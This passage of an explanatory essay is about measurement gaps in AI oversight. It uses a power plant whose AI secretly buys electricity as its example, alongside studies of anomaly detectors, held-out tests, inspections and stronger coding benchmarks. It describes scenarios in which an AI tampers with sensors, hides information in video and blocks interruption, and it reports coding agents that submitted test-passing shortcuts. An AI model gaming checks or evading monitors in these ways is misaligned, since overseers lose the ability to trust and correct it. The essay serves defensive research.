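EleutherAI, a research group, has tested simpler methods related to ARC's idea. It trained language models so that when a prompt mentions Alice, they answer as accurately as they can, and when it mentions Bob, they use a rule of thumb that is only sometimes right. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions then has to recognise when a model is answering hard questions as Bob. In the first version, published in 2023, EleutherAI reports that a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95.

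That version was too easy because the detector only had to recognize the word "Alice", so a harder version uses 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The trusted questions use four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions use the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. The trusted questions come from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest.

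None of the detectors builds an explanation of the kind ARC has in mind. Most measure how far the model's activations lie from those on trusted questions. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)},$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is their average on trusted questions, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary there. A deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted activations hardly vary. Other detectors estimate how much each part of the network contributed to the answer, which is closer to asking for a reason.

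Johnston and colleagues compared two models of similar size, the older Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector for Mistral, which used the unlabelled test questions as well as trusted ones, had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Among detectors that had only trusted questions, the best averages were 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The table shows the average over detectors for each task.

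| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn Bob's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |

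In an update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave work on the method a lower priority. Its main concern was that a model can behave in a clearly unusual way without these detectors reliably flagging it. The evidence that detection gets worse on better models is weaker than the averages suggest. On three tasks, Llama never properly learned to answer as Bob, so there was little to detect. On sentiment, the detectors averaged close to chance on both models. That leaves city populations as the one task where both models learned the behaviour and detection collapsed on only one of them. The researchers say the drop may be peculiar to this pair of models.

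One result bears more directly on gaps because it concerns questions where Bob's rule of thumb happens to give the right answer. The result is then good but the method is abnormal, much as with bought electricity. The detector that did best on Mistral wasn't merely detecting wrong answers, since it did about as well on these questions as on those where Bob and Alice differ. It scored 0.93 against 0.96 on Mistral, and 0.81 against 0.77 on Llama.

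The detectors may have been picking up the kind of name in the prompt rather than the method of reasoning. Mistral failed to learn distinct behaviour for Bob on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), yet the detectors still averaged 0.88 on that task. EleutherAI also found that the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob largely predicted how well detection worked. Such a detector would flag a purchase if purchases put the AI in a distinctive internal state, but it might react just as strongly to solar panels.

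### ARC's change of direction

ARC has since made mechanistic anomaly detection a peripheral part of its programme. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from June 2026, lists it as an optional ingredient. The writer finds the hope sensible in plain English but says that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, and he thinks a working version would solve reward hacking. For now, ARC works mostly on understanding why models perform well at all.

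Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, gives a similar reason in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations would let developers define training goals in terms of what causes good readings. But he thinks the main obstacle will be finding the explanations, and he puts the chance that this is about as tractable as training the network below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

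Critics doubt that any training objective could pick out good explanations. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, one commenter points out that people could have raised the same objection to neural networks. A network doesn't have room to store every fact separately, such as that apples fall and that pears fall, so it replaces them with a theory, even though nobody specifies when it should. The comparison makes ARC's hope more plausible, but it doesn't identify an objective that would pick out good explanations.

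The work that replaced anomaly detection at ARC has a clearer target. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as learning more about a network's outputs by analysing its weights than by running it on random inputs. In the paper's motivating scheme, developers build a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs, and train the model to avoid producing them. Better estimates would help with failures too rare to appear in any test. But the scheme takes the detector's labels as given. If the detector at the plant used only the output meters, every purchase would count as a success, even with a perfect estimate of how often outputs would be flagged.

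## Adding measurements that cover the gap

An overseer who wants bought electricity to count as a failure can install an instrument that responds to it. A new instrument adds *coverage* if it measures a new quantity, and *redundancy* if it measures one the overseer already measures. Redundancy makes the existing readings more precise and harder to fake. In the linear model of the plant, a redundant instrument's row in $H$ is a weighted sum of the existing rows, while a row that adds coverage is not. A meter on the second connection would add coverage, as would a gauge on the gas pipe that feeds the generators.

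Suppose the generators turn half the energy in the gas into electricity, so that generating 500 megawatt-hours takes 1,000 megawatt-hours of gas. On a day when the plant generates 100 and buys 400, the gauge reads 200. If the plant has both the gauge and the intake meter, the overseer can check that

$$\text{output} = \text{intake} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gas}.$$

Without the gauge, an AI could hide the purchase by hacking the intake meter to read 0. With the gauge, the left side comes to 500 and the right side to 100, so a consistency check raises an alarm. Even a quite imprecise gauge can expose a purchase of 400, but if the plant's efficiency varies by 5% from day to day, the gauge won't reliably expose a purchase of 20.

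These instruments are easy to choose once somebody has thought of purchases. AI safety researchers have also proposed ways to find or use extra measurements when nobody knows what is missing. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2022), Christiano describes several of these proposals and gives situations in which each would fail. He claims that these failures are possible but leaves open how likely they are.

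### Held-out measurements

A *held-out measurement* is one that the overseer uses only for checking, not for training or scoring. In the version Christiano discusses, people look at a second set of sensors before labeling training data for a reporter, the model that answers questions about what the AI knows. With the extra sensors, they sometimes notice tampering that the first set missed.

His counterexample is an improved human simulator, which predicts the readings of both sets and reports what a person would conclude from all of them. This needn't take much more computation than the original simulator. The AI may notice the new sensors, or infer from its overseers' past behaviour where they probably put them. It doesn't have to be sure, because it can predict what a suspected sensor would show and proceed as if a person had seen the reading. A commenter on the forum suggested training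 the AI only on data from before the installation and leaving out anything about the overseers' actions. That would hide the particular sensors, but a capable AI might still guess that careful overseers have installed some.

Another proposal from the forum drops the reporter. A planner chooses the plan $A$ that promises the best score $u$ on the scored readings $o$:

$$A^* = \arg\max_A \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(o) \mid A\,].$$

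The held-out readings do not appear in this formula, so the planner gains nothing by making them look good and won't fake them if doing so takes any effort. A separate predictor forecasts both sets of readings for the chosen plan, and the overseer looks for a mismatch. The same reasoning applies to gaps in what the measurements cover. An AI scored on the output meters has no reason to burn gas just to change the reading on a gauge that doesn't affect its score.

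A plan can still fool a held-out sensor by accident. Commenters pointed out that a screen placed some distance in front of a scored camera also blocks the view of a held-out camera beside it. They expected this problem to get worse as the number of scored cameras grows. The easiest way to fool one camera may be to put a picture in front of the lens, which a second camera would expose, but the easiest way to fool a whole grid may be a counterfeit diamond, which fools the held-out cameras too. A held-out measurement should therefore be of a different kind from the scored ones, so that faking it takes separate work. A secret eighth meter on the output line would not help, because it would read 500 on the day of the purchase, just like the other seven.

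Engineers have made a similar proposal for protecting factories and power plants from hackers. In *The More the Merrier*, Giraldo, Tang and colleagues (2020) add hidden sensors that serve only to detect attacks. They describe the new measurements as "independent, but correlated" and report that these make it harder for an attacker to feed in false data unnoticed. Correlation matters because the overseer has to know roughly what the hidden sensor should read.

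A thief or a dishonest contractor, unlike the planner, wants to fool the overseer and will also fake the held-out readings if they can. One suggestion is to use earlier readings as held-out data. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the fake will lack it, and comparing the fake with old pictures would show the difference. This fails if the thief has studied the diamond closely or replaced it before the first picture.

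Gabor and colleagues tested held-out measurements of the same kind as the scored ones. They took 154 hard programming problems, hid a random 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), and gave coding agents the rest. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted six shortcuts that passed every visible test. These programs worked on many inputs without solving the problem, for instance by searching small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The hidden tests caught three of the six, but also flagged two honest solutions, each of which failed a single hidden test. A random share of a test suite tends to have the same gaps as the rest, so hiding it works best against programs that memorise particular answers.

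A held-out measurement also loses value as developers act on it. They might build an AI, find that the gas gauge contradicts the meters, scrap the design and try another. One commenter thought such an alarm should be a last line of defence that ideally never sounds, and that a team planning to retry after each alarm would probably fool itself. Another replied that the evidence weakens gradually instead of vanishing after one use.

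An invented example shows how fast it might weaken. Suppose that if honest AI is easy to build, 75% of designs are honest, 5% fool the gauge as well as the meters, and 20% get caught. If it is hard to build, the figures are 10%, 10% and 80%. Before the first test, the developers consider both equally likely. A design that passes at the first attempt then has an 85% chance of being honest. If three designs fail and the fourth passes, the fourth has only a 53% chance, because the failures suggest that honest AI is hard to build. This assumes that each design is a fresh start. Developers who adjust one design until the alarm stops would have even less reason for confidence.

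### Sensors that nobody has built

Developers can't install every conceivable sensor, but they might train a model to predict what each would show. They would place real sensors at random positions and angles, then train the model to predict each reading from a description of the sensor. They could then use the model to predict readings for thousands of sensors that don't exist. A more ambitious version describes the sensors in ordinary language and searches for a "pivotal" one, whose predicted reading would change a person's verdict.

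This search is the most interesting of the proposals for a shared blind spot. A person who sees only the output meters would call the day of the purchase a success, but not if they also saw a predicted reading for the second connection. The search could in principle find that missing meter even if no one had thought of purchases.

In one of the Alignment Research Center post's two main counterexamples, every sensor in the training data really existed. A model that represents the plant accurately also encodes the fact that the second connection has no meter. When somebody asks for that meter's reading, the model may treat the description as a mistake or a trick and predict whatever usually follows such an entry in the data.

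Several replies proposed ways to train this behaviour away. One suggested filming a scene with only a camera, repeating it with a microphone installed, and training the model to predict the second run's sound from the first run's pictures. A model that treated the microphone as absent would do badly. Another suggested asking questions that don't require the sensor to exist, such as what pattern the light passing through a given point would form on a screen. Christiano answered that a model trained on such data may just learn to predict whatever process produced the data. This seems manageable for ordinary meters, which engineers can install, record and remove, but it is a bigger obstacle for sensors that nobody can build.

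The other counterexample is that there may be nothing for any sensor to detect. An AI could fill the vault with tiny machines that replace each object with an imitation and fake the result of almost any test. A less exotic possibility is that it searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds, so the correct prediction for a hypothetical sensor would be the tampered reading. One respondent doubted that such machines could evade every possible instrument while still spreading, and asked for a specific example of harm that no small set of futuristic sensors could detect.

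The purchase is much easier to detect, because 400 megawatt-hours pass through an ordinary cable and nobody fakes anything. But the method needs a predictor that has computed how much electricity the AI bought, and a predictor that only forecasts the output meters may never have computed this. The search could also turn up readings that alarm people without good reason. The suggested replies are to restrict the search to familiar types of sensor and to require an explanation of under five pages that a committee could check.

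### Experiments after the fact

An overseer who doubts a good result can also test it. One proposal is to ask a second AI for an experiment that would show that the result only looks good. For the vault, the second AI might explain how to build an X-ray machine that would reveal that the room is empty.

At the plant, a good experiment would be to open the switch on the second connection. If the AI is buying four fifths of the electricity, the flow on the output line drops by four fifths. In the linear model, opening the switch sets $b$ to zero, so the existing output meters measure $g$ alone. An experiment can therefore cover the gap without a new instrument. The test has to be a surprise, because an AI that knows the schedule can run the generators for that hour. Some evidence also remains afterward, such as the gas bill and the sellers' invoices.

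Christiano's first worry is that the AI has already tampered with the instruments that would record the experiment or the equipment that would carry it out. The AI's own need for working sensors and motors might limit the damage, but it could have built other tools for itself, or kept a camera useful while making its pictures look innocent, for example by hiding information in the fine detail of a video.

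He also worries that the AI could use the experiment to tamper, since an AI that has to show that something is wrong may find it easiest to cause a problem itself. At the plant, it might order electricity and then present the invoice as evidence. If it can produce alarming evidence whatever happened earlier, that evidence doesn't help anyone determine what did happen.

Overseers could allow only steps they understand, or trust only short experiments, on the theory that revealing a fraud takes less work than inventing one. Christiano imagines an AI that takes $10N + 100$ steps to tamper, after which exposing it takes $N$ steps. Exposure takes 10 steps if the AI tampered for 200, far fewer than the 100 or so needed to invent a fraud, but 200 steps if it tampered for 2,100. The most thorough tampering would then look safer than an honest result, because revealing it takes longer than faking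 evidence against an innocent AI. Purchases are less of a problem, since opening one switch exposes them.

A related proposal is to interrupt the AI partway, because hidden tampering may begin with the same steps as clumsier tampering that people would notice. Christiano's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that cuts its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Any interference then stops the AI before it does anything visible. A purchase is easier to interrupt, because someone who visits the plant at noon may find the generators cold.

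### Inspecting a random sample

Overseers rarely have the money to inspect every result thoroughly, but they can inspect a random sample of the results that look good. At the plant, an inspector might examine the generators, the gas supply, both connections and the accounts. If a fraction $p$ of apparent successes exploits the gap and an inspection always reveals it, the chance that $n$ inspections all miss it is

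$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1% and 300 inspections, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%.

The same formula gives a limit on $p$ when the inspections find nothing. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, at least 95% of such samples would have contained an exploit. Three hundred clean inspections therefore support a limit of about 1%, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 inspections. Sampling is good for finding habits, and poor for finding rare disasters.

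These figures assume that inspections find every exploit. If an inspection reveals only a fraction $s$ of exploits, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$, so an inspector who finds half of them needs twice as many inspections to reach the same limit. An inspector who only recalibrates the output meters has an $s$ of zero for purchases, so clean reports put no limit on how many purchases took place. The overseer can estimate $s$ by secretly arranging some purchases and counting how many the inspector finds, but the estimate covers only exploits that somebody has already imagined.

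Inspections can also change what training rewards. In the earlier example of training at the plant, honest generation reached 500 in 70% of attempts and purchases did so in 98%. Suppose a reading of 500 earns 1 point, the overseer inspects a random fraction $q$ of those days, and a purchase that comes to light earns $-K$ instead. The average reward for attempting a purchase is

$$0.98\,\big[1 - q(1+K)\big],$$

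which falls below the 0.7 for honest attempts once $q(1+K)$ exceeds about 0.29. If the AI merely loses its point, the overseer has to inspect 29% of the days. With a penalty of 9 points, 3% is enough.

This requires few resources, but it trains the AI against the inspections as well as the meters. If the inspector never checks a third connection, training now favours purchases through it. To measure how often the AI exploits a gap, an overseer therefore needs a second set of inspections that never affects the reward, preferably done by someone who looks for different things than the first inspector.

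### Stronger tests for accepted code

Software offers the best data on the effects of adding coverage, because researchers can run new tests on old solutions. Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with the tests that programmers submitted alongside the official fix.

The 30 highest-ranked coding agents produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one problem, a program has to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 solutions passed without converting the password to text. They would have failed on a password stored as a number.

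Programmers use "coverage" for the share of a program's lines that the tests run, which is a narrower idea than covering the outcome. Running a line does little good if no test checks the part of its result that matters. In Yu and colleagues' study, extra tests written by a language model exposed at least one wrong solution on 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for relevant lines that no test had run raised the number only to 198. The researchers then had a model write plausible but wrong solutions that passed all the tests so far, and wrote tests to reject them, which raised the number to 251.

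An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same solutions, about 1%. A developer who relied on it would have estimated the problem at a twentieth of the size that the later tests found. The UTBoost tests were a kind of inspection with a low $s$, and the developer could not have known that from their results alone.

New tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 of the 500 problems required some peculiarity of the official fix, and they corrected those tests by hand. Without those problems, the number of rejected solutions falls to 1,683, or 15% of the total. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same fault in tests that programmers wrote to validate one specific change. Adding measurements can therefore remove some fake positives but cause some honest work to be rejected, and an overseer who counts only the rejections will overestimate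 the gain.

The harder tasks did not have better tests. Strengthening the tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 46% of the problems, and by 14.6 points on the easier collection.

Some wrong solutions fix the bug but damage something else. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty additional changes account for 36.4% of the solutions that were certainly incorrect despite passing all the developers' tests. Tests written to check a fix can miss damage elsewhere, just as meters on the output don't measure the river downstream.

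### Maintainers and AI reviewers

A person who reads the code can notice things that no test checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it means accepting it.)

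That figure already allows for the reviewers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, without saying who had written what. The projects had previously accepted all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them. Dividing the AI agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 corrects for this. The corrected rates were on average 24 percentage points below the agents' test scores.

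Only some of the rejections were fake positives. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Whether a clumsy but working fix counts as a failure depends on the outcome the overseer cares about. METR also points out that the agents had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more capable models may well do better.

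Tests and reviewers are useful together because they miss different problems. A maintainer may see at once that a change is in the wrong place and still miss an error that appears only with a particular input. METR's reviewers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests.

The software company Cognition built this combination into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote tasks and decided what would make a change acceptable. Hidden tests check the program's behaviour, other checks limit which files a change may touch, and a language model reviews style and design. The agent's own tests have to fail on the original, broken code, because a test that passes there can't have detected the bug. Lu, Pan and colleagues report that the benchmark accepts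 wrong solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Other models fell much further, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%. The new version has larger tasks as well as stricter requirements, so the drop doesn't measure how many faulty solutions the old checks had accepted. The score is also a weighted total over many criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one gets zero.

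AI systems can also be reviewers, and they are much cheaper than maintainers. Gabor and colleagues compared several AI reviewers with the researchers' own held-out tests. On the problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and one version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 classified the agents' solutions without error, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program that had an adjustable setting. The AI reviewers also caught the shortcuts that had passed the held-out tests.

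This is good evidence that reading the code added coverage, but weaker evidence that the judges miss nothing. The sample contained only 12 true cases. People reviewed every solution that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, but spot-checked only some of the rest. A shortcut that every judge missed would therefore usually have been counted as honest work. Because language models tend to make the same mistakes, such cases are more likely than if the judges made mistakes independently.

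An AI reviewer adds coverage only if it receives information that the other measurements leave out. At the plant, a reviewer that reads the AI's log will find the orders for electricity, but one that sees only a daily report of the meter readings adds no more coverage than another output meter would, however intelligent it is.

### Looking for a gap nobody knows about

Overseers can search for unknown gaps by trying to satisfy the measurements without achieving the intended outcome. They can also go through each part of the outcome and ask which measurement responds to it.

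Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, automated the first approach for SWE-bench Verified. They slightly changed the official fix for each problem so that it should behave incorrectly. If the altered version still passed every test, the tests had a gap. In the linear model, this is a search for the change $v$ that defines a shared blind spot. They found at least one such version for 385 of the 500 problems (77%).

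Agents had not necessarily exploited all of those gaps. Li and colleagues wrote 1,014 new tests for 211 of the problems, and the success rates of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. They kept a test only if it accepted the official fix, rejected an altered version, and still accepted the official fix after harmless rewriting, such as renaming its variables.

Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of 77 problems by the reason the tests had missed the change.

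| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 55.8% | A fix handles several security settings, but the test tries one |
| Untested path through the fix | 19.5% | A fix covers custom and default behaviour, but the test covers only custom |
| Weak check of the result | 16.9% | A test checks the contents of a page but not whether it is the right type of object |
| Missing surroundings | 7.8% | The tests lack the environmental context in which the fault would matter |

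The number of gaps found depended heavily on the search method. A set of 32 mechanical edits, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", exposed gaps in only 50 problems. A language model that had read the tests and looked for something they would miss found gaps in 380. A stronger model might find more, so the 77% is best read as a minimum, although it could be too high if some of the altered versions were in fact acceptable.

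People can do the same work by hand. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a "hack report", playing a lazy or hostile programmer who tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the official one, to check whether the criteria are too strict. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for more tricks. At the power plant, the engineers might take an honest day's plan, cross out the step of burning gas, and ask how the meters could still read 500. They would probably think of the second connection within minutes.

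The other approach starts with a list of everything the owner wants.

| What the owner wants | Which instrument responds now | What could be added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 megawatt-hours go out on the line | The output meters | Nothing |
| The plant generated them | None | An intake meter and a gas gauge |
| It generated them that day | None | A reading of what any batteries hold |
| Somebody inspected the boiler | None | Unannounced visits |
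| The river stayed cool enough for fish | None | A thermometer downstream |

The overseer then needs to test each added measurement with an attack designed for it. If the overseer installed the gas gauge without the intake meter, the AI could burn 1,000 megawatt-hours of gas, waste most of the heat and still buy the electricity, and the readings from the gauge and the output meters would look right. With both instruments, the intake meter would read 400 megawatt-hours and the gas would account for another 500, for a total of 900, which is 400 more than the output.

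A list like this is limited by what its writers think to include, and people leave much of what they want unstated. Cognition grades AI agents on some of these unstated requirements as part of thoroughness. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug in one part of a program should also fix the same bug in a neighbouring part. The company's audits also found faults in solutions that projects had already adopted. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution now differs from the original project's, and an AI agent discovered a security flaw in one of the originals. Both test-strengthening studies treat the official fix as correct, so their methods would have accepted that flaw.

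An overseer could estimate how many gaps remain with a method that biologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately. If one finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's gaps. If it has also found about half of all the gaps, the total is about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that a team is equally likely to find a gap whether or not the other team has found it. Teams with the same training, or two copies of the same model, will tend to find the same gaps, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any gap that neither team could think of.
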